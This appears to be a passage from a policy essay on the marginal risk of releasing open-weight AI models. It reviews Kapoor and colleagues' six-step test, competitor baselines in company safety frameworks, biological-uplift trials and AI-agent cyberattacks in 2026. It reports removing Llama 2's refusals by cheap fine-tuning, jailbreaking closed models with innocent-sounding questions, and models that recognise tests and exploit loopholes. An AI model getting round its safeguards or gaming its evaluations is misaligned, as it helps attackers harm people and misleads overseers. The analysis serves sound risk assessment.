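Six of the seven studies were incomplete. Nearly all of them described the threat clearly, but four offered nothing on marginal risk. Musser, for example, showed that language models make propaganda cheaper to write, but did not show that the cost of writing was what held propagandists back. Kapoor and colleagues think distribution, which requires maintaining fake accounts and evading moderators, probably costs far more.

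The only study to satisfy all six steps, by Thiel and colleagues, found that open models add a real danger. They found that less than 1 percent of the abuse material on the forums they examined was photorealistic and computer-generated, described the existing laws and the databases that platforms use to recognise known images, and traced most of the generated material to Stable Diffusion.

Seger and colleagues' analysis of cyberattacks, one of several risks their paper covers, got three partial marks and three blanks:

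- On the threat, it described the creation of malware in very broad terms and did not identify the attackers.
- On existing risk, it did not discuss how common malware attacks are, how much damage they do, or which kinds it had in mind.
- On existing defences, it mentioned bug bounties (rewards for people who report security flaws) but did not examine how well they work.
- On marginal risk, it gave no evidence that open models had contributed to any cyber incident by helping someone write malware. It also did not compare open models with what an attacker could find on the internet or get from a closed model by jailbreaking or fine-tuning it.
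- On new defences, it discussed bug bounties and staged release, and acknowledged that open models help safety research, but did not consider using language models for cyberdefence.
- On uncertainty, it called the offence-defence balance tentative without working out what that meant for cybersecurity or what resources the most worrying attackers have.

Most of these criticisms are fair. Seger and colleagues could have said in 2023 who the attackers were and what those attackers could already do. The complaint about past incidents is weaker, because their claim was about future models, which had not been released and so could not have caused any incidents.

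Kapoor and colleagues stress that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong, but it does not show on its own that open models increase the risk. They chose studies that discussed openness in some way and did not require them to compare open models with anything else, so most of the seven lost marks on a question they had not set out to answer. Ovadya and Whittlestone, for example, wrote in 2019, three years before Stable Diffusion. "Six out of seven" therefore fairly describes a gap in the research, but it is not an estimate of how often such research is wrong, or evidence that the risk is low.

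One of the paper's co-authors did not keep to that distinction when announcing its release in the Open Source Initiative's *New risk assessment framework offers clarity for open AI models*. The co-author correctly reported that the evidence was insufficient, but also hoped for debate about "today's reality, rather than hypothetical, future scenarios". The sixth step of the test calls for such scenarios, in the form of forecasts about how capable and cheap models will become.

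### Compared with what?

The result of the fourth step depends on what the analyst compares the model with. Kapoor and colleagues mention web search, older software and closed models, and also allow hypothetical baselines, such as the same model offered only through an API.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shows how much the choice matters. Before publishing the weights in August 2025, OpenAI tested the model on practical laboratory knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), it scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model and about the same as open models that DeepSeek and Moonshot had already published. The best models came within five points of human experts' estimated score.

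Compared with the open models already available, gpt-oss-120b added almost nothing. It was also no more capable than OpenAI's closed model, but the baseline there should be the help an attacker could get from the closed model despite OpenAI's safeguards. Compared with web search, the increase could be much larger because gpt-oss-120b scored near expert level, although a test score alone cannot show how much a beginner would gain.

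Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, distinguish two kinds of baseline. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI, for instance by assuming the technology of 2023, while a post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. They reviewed AI developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about which baseline they used. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also raises the question of whether a company should count its own earlier models or only its competitors'. It warns against counting models that competitors are merely expected to release, because each company could then justify acting recklessly by expecting the others to do the same.

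The two kinds of baseline suit different decisions. A developer deciding whether to publish one more model wants to know how much risk that release would add, so it makes sense to include the models people can already download in the baseline. A government deciding how much to spend on vaccines or on securing hospitals' computers needs to know how much the total risk has risen, and a post-AI baseline would leave out most of that rise.

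### What the test leaves out

Kapoor and colleagues say that their test cannot determine whether a developer should release a model. It does not weigh the added risk against the benefits, or account for what society loses if the developer withholds the model. A model that adds some risk may still be worth publishing.

The test also covers only known threats, because an analyst has to name the threat in the first step. This is a bigger problem for open models, since their release is irreversible. The test excludes accidents as well, because Kapoor and colleagues define marginal risk in terms of intentional misuse.

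Finally, the test cannot make several parties act together, even when it shows that they need to. To reduce faked sexual images, for instance, the developers of open image generators would have to work with social media companies and with sites such as CivitAI, where users share customised models.

### Small increases that add up

The main objection to marginal risk is that small increases can add up over repeated releases. Suppose an attacker has a 1 percent chance of carrying out an attack, and a rule permits any release that raises this chance by at most a tenth of its current value. The first release brings it to 1.1 percent, an increase that hardly seems worth preventing. But if every release uses its full allowance, the chance after *n* releases is 1.1ⁿ percent. The table compares this rule with one that lets each release add a fixed 0.1 percentage points.

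| Releases (invented figures) | Each adds a tenth of the current risk | Each adds 0.1 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| 25 | 10.8% | 3.5% |

All of these releases passed. Under the first rule, the 25th release alone adds almost a full percentage point, nearly as much as the original risk. This is one reason to state marginal risk in absolute terms, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends. Its example is that a 5 percent increase in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent increase in deaths from shark attacks. Absolute limits slow the accumulation of risk shown in the table but do not stop it.

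The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, also warns that total risk can rise substantially even if the marginal risk of each release looks acceptable. It adds that marginal risk is difficult to estimate because the effects of a release depend so much on context.

The invented figures leave out any improvement in defences. If defenders cut the attacker's chances by a tenth between releases, the total would hardly change, because 1.1 times 0.9 is 0.99. Whether risk accumulates therefore depends on the fifth step of the test, and an analyst who judges each release in isolation may not notice that defenders are falling behind.

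A post on the forum LessWrong, *marginal risk is bs*, points out that developers can get around a limit on each release by taking smaller steps. It also argues that if ten companies each raise the risk by 1 percent in a month, the total rises by 10 percent. That calculation holds only if each company's model adds abilities the others lack. But *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, considers it unlikely that a second dangerous model would add nothing, because an attacker can combine the strengths of both. The LessWrong post suggests limiting how fast risk may rise instead of the size of each step. With many developers, someone would have to divide that allowance among them, and the test doesn't solve that kind of coordination problem.

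### Fixed limits

The usual reply is to measure risk against a fixed standard. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) held that companies or regulators must set a stable level of tolerable risk before they use marginal risk. If the limit in the invented example were 2 percent, the eighth release would cross it.

Other industries have limits like this, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives two examples. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

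Nobody can yet calculate such figures with any confidence for an AI-assisted catastrophe. Williams and colleagues explain that such events are rare, depend heavily on circumstances, and have produced little data. Much of the appeal of marginal risk is that it is easier to find out whether one model is more dangerous than another than to say how dangerous either one is.

Competition is the other difficulty. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that a fixed historical standard is clear and consistent but could hold a company back while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. It acknowledges that a moving standard may lead to "risk creep", and treats the choice between them as an open question.

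A fixed baseline would reveal accumulated risk, but not necessarily how a developer should respond. Once public models have pushed the risk past the limit, blocking another equally capable model changes little. Only better defences can reduce the existing danger, so Alaga and Chen advise developers to state which baseline they use and to prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable.

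### Evidence that arrives too late

Another objection is that the evidence in the fourth step may come only after a release that nobody can reverse. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* raises the possibility that the dangers of open models will become clear only after a major misuse, which could turn the public against openness.

If evidence means a record of past incidents, the objection is decisive for any model with a new dangerous ability. Kapoor and colleagues suggest this reading when they criticize Seger and colleagues for not showing that open models had contributed to cyber incidents.

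But a developer can apply the steps without an actual disaster. Before release, it can fine-tune its own model to be as harmful as possible and compare the result with what is already available. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss and, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, reported that the altered versions did not reach its threshold for high capability. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.ai, recommends such tests for open-weight releases.

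These tests can miss things. Attackers have years to find better ways of altering a published model, while the developer has perhaps a few weeks. Tse and colleagues also point out that advanced models increasingly recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. The objection therefore still applies to the first open model to reach a new level of ability. For later models of similar strength, experience with the first provides some of the missing evidence.

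A developer can also gather evidence while it still controls the weights. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners evaluated the model first, then more people got access, including through an API. Z.ai published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. A staged release would probably catch common kinds of misuse, but it is less likely to catch a patient attacker, who has good reason to wait for a copy that nobody monitors.

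How much evidence to require before restricting a model remains a matter of judgement. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes sharing more capable models under suitable conditions and restricting access when there are credible threats of misuse, which leaves open what makes a threat credible. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that too much caution would stifle open models, and agrees with Eiras and colleagues that companies other than the model's developer can also prevent harm. That is a good reason to wait for evidence about threats these companies can contain, but a poor reason to wait when a single successful attack could kill thousands of people before anyone had learned from it.

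### Marginal risk in company policies

Kapoor and colleagues had used marginal risk to judge the release of open models, but by 2025 the largest developers were using it to decide when they could weaken their own safeguards, including those on closed models. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the 13 organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025 (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred directly or indirectly to risk relative to competitors' models.

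Anthropic's policy at the time said it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. It would also press the US government to regulate. OpenAI's policy allowed a similar change under stricter conditions. OpenAI would have to rigorously confirm what the other company had done, judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

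Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 permitted weaker security for a model if it was no more capable than public models with weaker protection. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that the framework also allowed comparisons with competitors to justify deploying a model. Microsoft compared its models with the tools already available, including open-weight models. Amazon compared its models with public research and existing tools such as web search.

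Meta set the bar highest. Under its February 2025 framework, a model reached the critical threshold only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". Taken literally, this rule would exempt two equally dangerous models, since the catastrophe could happen with either one. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applied the rule in practice. They illustrate the same problem in law with a worker who spends time at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some countries would still hold all of them liable.

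The argument that another weakly protected model makes no difference also rests on assumptions about attackers. Williams and colleagues list three: attackers know about the competitor's dangerous model, they can switch to it easily, and they gain nothing from using both models together. They doubt that these assumptions hold in general. The argument fails for accidents, such as harmful medical advice, because more users will use an unsafe model.

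These policies create a problem that an ordinary marginal-risk analysis of an open release would miss. If a company publishes a capable model with weak safeguards, competitors may treat it as a new baseline and relax their own safeguards. The effect of the release then includes how other companies respond. Williams and colleagues warn that the least responsible developer could set the standard for everyone.

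Researchers had not settled on a common baseline by 2026 either. Ziosi and colleagues found developers comparing their models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous models and competitors' models. They list as an open problem the lack of a comparable measure that would detect rising risk across the industry. Tse and colleagues observe that most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with existing tools and closed models, the same gap that Kapoor and colleagues found in 2024.

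Tse and colleagues use marginal risk to decide how much checking an open model needs. A model more capable than the best closed ones should get the most intensive testing, along with an outside audit. A model about as capable as the best closed ones needs standard tests, and one well below them needs only light checks. Because the best closed models keep improving, a model that required an audit one year might qualify for light checks a few years later, even though its dangerous abilities haven't changed. Under the framework, developers should guard against this by periodically reviewing whether accumulated progress calls for a different threshold, and by suspending any release that crosses a "red line", an outcome defined as unacceptable whatever other models can do.

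## Evidence on biological weapons

Seger and colleagues argued that some future models should not be open, and help with biological weapons was one of the main dangers they had in mind. Researchers have run experiments to test whether models provide such help. The best-known experiment on an open-weight model left out the obvious comparison, which is between people who do a task with a language model and people who do it with only the internet.

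### The MIT hackathon

Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access …*, described an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) where 17 people played terrorists. The participants ranged from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology, and they were asked to find out how to obtain the virus behind the 1918 influenza pandemic. Gopal and colleagues chose this virus because people today have some immunity through its descendants, so it would probably fail to spread. Participants put their requests to two versions of the largest Llama 2, the standard chat model and one whose safeguards had been removed at a cost of about $200. They could also search the web.

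The 17 participants had instructions to be completely open about their murderous intentions. People could trick the standard Llama 2 with a disguised request, but it usually refused a blatant one, so under this rule it could stand in for a future model with near-perfect safeguards. Eleven participants followed the rule closely. The standard model almost always refused their requests, while the altered model nearly always tried to help.

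After one to three hours, no participant had all the information on the researchers' checklist, though one came very close. All but one found the altered model much more helpful than the standard one, but it also invented facts and citations, which slowed them down considerably. Gopal and colleagues then asked the altered model for the items that participants had missed, and it could supply each one when asked the right question.

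The experiment measured the effect of removing a model's refusals. It could not show whether the altered model helped more than a search engine, because no group used only the internet. Gopal and colleagues had compiled the checklist from websites and scientific publications, so at least an expert could find the material without AI.

Gopal and colleagues concluded that publishing the weights of more capable future models, "no matter how robustly safeguarded", would spread the ability to acquire pandemic agents. The claim about safeguards follows from their experiment and later research on fine-tuning, but the claim that future models would provide this ability is a forecast. They accepted that models at the time were arguably not yet too dangerous to publish, but said future models would be.

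Besides the missing comparison, Kapoor and colleagues pointed out that the study did not consider controls on buying raw materials or how easily an attacker could get the same help by jailbreaking a closed model.

### The dispute over the GovAI paper's sources

In the November 2023 essay *Propaganda or Science*, 1a3orn (2023), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, checked the GovAI paper's sources on biology. The writer held that these sources should show both that a model provides information people can't easily get elsewhere and that a lack of such information is what stops people from making biological weapons.

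It discusses eight of the paper's sources:

- two papers on AI agents that plan chemistry experiments
- a statement from a meeting on biosecurity
- OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4
- an Anthropic blog post about tests with biosecurity experts
- a newspaper article on testimony to the US Congress by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei
- an essay by Jonas Sandbrink on how AI might help people misuse biology
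- an experiment by Emily Soice and colleagues at MIT, in which students without scientific training questioned chatbots about pandemics

None of the eight published a comparison with the internet. Anthropic said that models could speed up an attacker beyond what the internet allows, but it did not release the data. Sandbrink called the risks largely speculative. The experiment by Soice and colleagues had no control group, but other policy papers also cited it. One, from the Center for AI Safety, used it to argue that AI will increase the number of potential bioterrorists. The hackathon paper came out too late for Seger and colleagues to cite, but 1a3orn criticised it for also lacking a control group. 1a3orn's essay did not check the GovAI paper's sources on other subjects, such as cyberattacks.

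A co-author of the GovAI paper commented on *Propaganda or Science*, accepting the criticism of the paper's biology sources and of how strongly it had put its case. Other readers objected that the essay accused the paper of wanting to ban open models, although the paper recommended no ban on existing ones. 1a3orn conceded that the essay should have paid more attention to the difference between current and future models, but added that the paper made factual claims about some indefinite future and policy proposals for the present.

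A co-author of the hackathon paper agreed that an internet-only group would have made the study much more rigorous, and that the study did not show that existing open models increase the risk. The co-author still defended the forecast, arguing that a language model is useful as a cheap tutor even if every fact it gives is already in a textbook. On this view, anyone who expects models to speed up drug research should also expect them to help with weapons. 1a3orn replied that a would-be attacker could get most of that tutoring from a closed model by asking innocent-sounding questions. If so, the tutor argument is a reason to worry about AI in general, and shows an added risk from open weights only where closed models would refuse to help or their developers would notice the misuse.

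An employee of SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind the hackathon paper, said that some of the evidence that convinces specialists is too dangerous to publish. 1a3orn answered that people who want laws based on secret evidence must be especially careful with the reasoning they do publish, and should invite critics to work with them.

The essay also suggested that Open Philanthropy, which had funded most of this work, might have got the conclusions it wanted. A commenter pointed out that the foundation had also funded research arguing that AI contributes little to biological risk. Whatever the funder's motives, 1a3orn was right about the sources. Seger and colleagues had a plausible argument about future models, but their citations made it look better tested than it was.

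### Two studies with a control group

Two studies published in early 2024 included the missing comparison. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) of the research organisation RAND had teams of researchers plan attacks. The other study was OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024).

| | Mouton and colleagues | OpenAI |
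|---|---|---|
| Participants | 12 teams of three in the main comparison | 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, 50 students |
| Comparison | 4 teams with the internet only, 8 with the internet and one of two models | Half of each group with the internet only, half with GPT-4 as well |
| Task | Write a complete attack plan for one of four scenarios | Answer five questions, one on each stage of making and using a weapon |
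| Time | Seven weeks, up to 80 hours per person | One session of up to five hours |
| Scoring | Eight experts, 1 to 9 | Experts unaware of who had used GPT-4, 1 to 10 |
| Average change with a model | 0.22 points lower | Accuracy 0.88 points higher for biologists, 0.25 for students |

In the RAND study, four experts in biology and four in security judged how feasible each plan was. The final score is the geometric mean of the two ratings, √(biology × operations), so a low rating in either area lowers the score more than it would in an ordinary average. One team with a model got 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations, which gave it a score of 2.37 instead of 2.88. Teams with the internet alone averaged 3.52 and teams with a model averaged 3.30. No plan in the study counted as satisfactory.

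The difference of 0.22 points was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), but with only 12 plans the study could easily have missed a real effect. The published scores imply a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with a model to 0.8 points better. Even if models improved plans by a full point, a study this size would have had only about an even chance of detecting it. Mouton and colleagues acknowledged that differences between teams probably mattered much more than access to a model, and recommended using more teams next time.

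Two of the three extra teams had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and their plans ranked lowest and third lowest of all 15 despite the AI help. The third, a team skilled at jailbreaking, wrote the highest-rated plan, although it went through a less demanding review. Mouton and colleagues attributed this result mainly to the team's careful reading of scientific papers.

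OpenAI had more participants, but it too warned that it could detect only very large effects. It ran many comparisons, some of which would look significant by chance, so it set a stricter standard for each, and none of the differences met it. OpenAI noted in a footnote that the gain in accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy. It also questioned the usual standard, which guards against false alarms, because overlooking a real danger could do far more harm.

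The studies also differed in how much the models refused. One of RAND's two models refused to answer many detailed questions, and the teams using it used search engines instead. OpenAI gave its students the ordinary GPT-4, but gave the biologists a research version that answered dangerous questions directly. That version resembles an open-weight model with its safeguards removed, and the biologists who used it had the largest gain in either study. But they also knew more biology than the students, so the study doesn't show how much of their larger gain came from the lack of refusals.

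### How each side used the results

In a footnote, Kapoor and colleagues cited both studies as having found that language models do "not significantly increase" access to the information an attacker needs. The studies had only failed to detect a significant increase, which is a weaker result. The footnote also gives a better argument, that a lack of information may not be what holds attackers back.

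Both studies give some support to that argument. Mouton and colleagues cite a database that lists only 36 attacks with biological weapons among 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years. OpenAI found dangerous information easier to locate online than it had expected, and concluded that laboratory access and practical expertise were more likely than information to be the main obstacles. But neither study tested what people could do in a laboratory.

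People worried about AI risk publicised the results. The person who posted *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs* on the Effective Altruism Forum had probably shared earlier claims about the danger, and thought it important to publicise a negative finding. The post quoted RAND's warning about variation between teams. A week later someone posted *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs*, although OpenAI's wording was "at most a mild uplift", not zero uplift.

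### Novices in a real laboratory

The next large study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), tested whether AI helps people do the practical work. The largest public controlled trial, it gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in the summer of 2025. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's two senior authors, had written *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025) for the Centre for the Governance of AI, whose earlier paper 1a3orn had criticised for its uncontrolled evidence.

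Participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received goals and safety training but no instructions, and had to choose their own materials. Of these participants, 76 were randomly assigned to use only the internet, and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The companies' safety classifiers, which normally block dangerous biology questions, were off.

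The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). With so few successes, the comparison is very imprecise, and the true effect of AI could have been anything from cutting the success rate by three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also reached this goal about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues then combined the results in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The data fit a modest benefit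 best, but they don't exclude a larger one or none.

During the trial, participants with AI came to think it helped them less than they had expected, while those without it became more confident that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

The trial tested only closed models, but if the best open models trail closed ones by 6 to 12 months, as in the estimates Casper and colleagues cite, open models of similar ability were probably available by the summer of 2026. Publishing models at that level would probably not have enabled many more beginners to do this kind of work. The trial is weaker evidence about trained biologists, who might gain more from the same answers, as the biologists in OpenAI's study seemed to.

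### Current thresholds and open-weight models

AI companies now define biological risk thresholds, levels of model ability at which they commit to stronger protection. According to the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

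The companies' actions are consistent with the laboratory trial. Hong and colleagues looked for an effect and did not clearly find one, but the companies acted because they could not rule out a danger. The companies and the researchers also relied on different evidence. Leading models outperform experts on written tests of biological knowledge and of planning and troubleshooting experiments, but these tests do not measure whether a beginner can get correct instructions from a model and then carry them out by hand.

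A company that publishes a model's weights can't rely on filters and monitoring afterward, so it must decide before release whether the model itself is safe enough. Two open-weight releases show how developers make that decision.

Meta tested whether its Code World Model could help people of low or moderate skill make medium-impact biological or chemical weapons, or help highly skilled people make high-impact biological ones. The tests ranged from public biology questions to private ones modelled on the steps of making a weapon. The model scored the same as or lower than similar open models, including gpt-oss-120b, and the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) concludes that publishing the model was unlikely to add catastrophic risk.

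Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers a much larger open-weight model, which has 501 billion parameters and was released in November 2026. Reflection rated Beam's effect on biological weapons as limited and compared the model with 12 other open models. Reflection also reports that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9 percent of harmful requests of all kinds, though fine-tuning could undo this.

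Both comparisons use other open models as the baseline, so they leave out the danger those models already pose. Neither measured what people could do with the model in a laboratory.

Tests of a language model on its own may also miss what it can do with other software. Biologists use specialised AI programs called biological design tools to work with genetic and molecular data. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that most of these tools are open source and have no safeguards. Richard Moulange, a co-author of the GovAI paper, told Transformer that he expects general AI agents to start running such tools for their users and explaining the results in plain language. A beginner could then use programs that now require an expert.

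### What a null result says about the next model

Kapoor and colleagues were right that the research available in 2023 and 2024 could not establish the marginal risk. Gopal and colleagues were right that removing safeguards is cheap, but their forecast that future open models would give people access to pandemic agents remains unproven. Amodei told Congress in 2023 that models might fill in all the missing steps of a biological attack within two to three years. By 2025, AI companies could no longer rule out that their models would seriously help novices, but in that summer's trial most beginners still could not finish, even with the best models.

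Whether later models will help more depends on why those beginners failed. If they lacked dexterity or practice, a more knowledgeable model may change little. But on one of the core tasks in the trial, the models often gave wrong designs and recommended the wrong materials, so the AI group placed its first orders sooner but was no more likely to order the right things. A better model could avoid those mistakes even if the user were no more skilled, so the 2025 result is weak evidence about how much such a model would help.

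Small effects also matter more here than in most fields. The forum essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* estimates that publishing models which significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year on average. Most of that comes from a small chance of a catastrophe. The essay puts the deaths from COVID-19 at 30 million, so a 0.1 percent yearly chance of a pandemic that bad means 30,000 expected deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 would take a chance of about 0.3 percent or a worse pandemic. The essay calls its estimate quite uncertain, and it depends heavily on how many competent people want to commit such an attack. Experiments with 153 people or 12 teams are too small to detect a change in risk of a fraction of a percent.

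A null result is therefore a fair argument for publishing models about as capable as the ones tested, provided the test allowed for the removal of safeguards, but it does not justify publishing a much stronger model. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026. A developer that wanted a similar trial to inform the release of a new open-weight model would have to withhold the weights until the results were available.

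## Evidence on cyberattacks and sexual imagery

Criminals break into computers and fake sexual images every day, so researchers can study real misuse. They have to estimate the danger of biological attacks from experiments, because almost nobody attempts one. Kapoor and colleagues demonstrated their six-step test on one cybersecurity threat and one involving sexual imagery. They judged that open models added little risk from the automated discovery of software flaws, but considerable risk from altered sexual images of people who had not consented. They called both analyses preliminary.

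### Why the two verdicts differed

Cyberattacks and fake sexual images both predate open models. Hackers already had fuzzing programs, which feed odd inputs into other software until it breaks, and free toolkits for finding weaknesses. People had faked sexual images with Photoshop and later with face-swapping software. By 2020, one Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women.

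The first difference was in what people had already done with open models. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which a malicious user had successfully used one to automate the search for software flaws. Sellers on the dark web advertised tools for this purpose, but it was unclear whether the tools ran on open models. People had, however, used open image generators to make vast numbers of fake sexual images, harming identifiable victims. They could fine-tune a generator to depict a particular person and share the resulting model, which others could then use without the skill that Photoshop requires. Many of these generators run on an iPhone or a MacBook.

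Keeping a model's weights private helps less against cyberattacks than one might expect, because looking for flaws is ordinary security work and even a developer who reads every request will struggle to tell an attacker from a defender. It helps more against sexual images of real people, because the developer of a closed image generator can block them, while users of an open one can easily get around such a block.

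A software company can run the same model that attackers use on its own code and repair the flaws before anyone exploits them. Google had already used language models to extend its fuzzing and to explain what malicious files do. A woman whose photographs someone has altered can't protect herself in this way with an image generator, so she depends on other people to take the image down.

These are good reasons for treating the cases differently, but part of the contrast may arise because outsiders can see fake images more easily than hacking. Fake images circulate and victims complain about them, while hackers have no reason to reveal which software they used to break in. The lack of known hacking cases in early 2024 was therefore weaker evidence that none had occurred than a similar lack would have been for images.

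In rating the cyber risk as low, Kapoor and colleagues explicitly assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools for finding flaws, that they would invest in using them, and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved.

### Attacks with open models in 2026

The missing cases have since appeared. In November 2026, three officials of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), a warning about attackers who use AI agents. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, quotes them as seeing "a marked rise" in such attacks since September. The attackers connect a language model to software that security testers built to probe networks with permission. The agent then tries everything the victim has exposed to the internet, in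 quick succession. For the model, attackers use "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell access to someone else's service.

None of the weaknesses was new, and the NCSC thinks ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it has seen. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, adds that the agents work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run. They are also noisy, so defenders can easily detect them, at least until someone builds a stealthier version. According to the FBI, both criminals and state-sponsored groups use the most prominent of these attack programs, which was reportedly used in an October attack on the European Commission.

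The security company CrowdStrike follows dozens of groups that let AI agents make decisions. According to Johnson, CrowdStrike analyst Eric Loui told a conference that many of these groups do well enough with older open models because the safeguards are easy to overcome. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker named the target and asked the model to find a way in, with hardly any instructions on how. The agent found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes. Loui's account casts doubt on Eiras and colleagues' expectation that attackers would lose interest in old open models.

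It is harder to say how much of the rise comes from open weights, because the NCSC's officials name open models and resold access together and do not say how many attacks involve each. Attackers can also misuse closed models. Palo Alto Networks' *The Dawn of the Autonomous Agent* describes an espionage campaign, run largely by AI agents, that Anthropic disrupted and reported. Without open models, some of the attackers the NCSC describes would presumably buy resold access instead. The attack software also matters, and it works with either kind of model.

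Open weights mainly lowered the price and removed the chance that a developer would step in, as Anthropic did. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, compared prices in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* One long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two closed Claude models, an estimated $46 with the open GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far in the attack, but an attacker may accept that because about seventy attempts with it cost as much as one with Claude.

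So the added risk in 2026 was mostly one of quantity. The fourth step of the test covers this case, and there are some signs that defenders are struggling to keep up. Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients*, reports that some firms lack the staff to handle the rise in attacks, which they blame on AI, though others in the industry disagree.

### How far open models trail closed ones

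Closed models usually reach a new level of ability before open ones. Until an open model catches up, defenders can prepare while the closed model's developer still controls who uses it and how. How long this takes matters a good deal for the first of the three assumptions, and several groups have tried to measure it.

AISI gave models 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst could do to ones that need an expert with more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Here GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations. The simulations also had no active defenders.

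The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the same model for its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* dates to October 2026, gives an estimate for the newer GLM-5.3. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into indexes of ability, provides averages for general ability, and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) provides a calculation. The most recent cyber result is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026).

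| Estimate | Ability | Open models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025 | Cyber | Released January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Cyber | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 4–5 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | Leading open models | 3 months on average |
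| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Leading open models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

(The CAISI figures, and AISI's for December, come from comparing release dates.)

The estimates disagree by several months, partly because the tests differ. CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in cyber than in general ability, while Epoch AI's figures suggest the opposite. None shows a cyber lag of a year or more in 2026. AISI thinks the gap has stayed about the same since July, while open and closed models have both become more capable. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a closed model from June 2026 on three new simulated networks with stronger security, even though Moonshot had tried to weaken its ability to write exploits.

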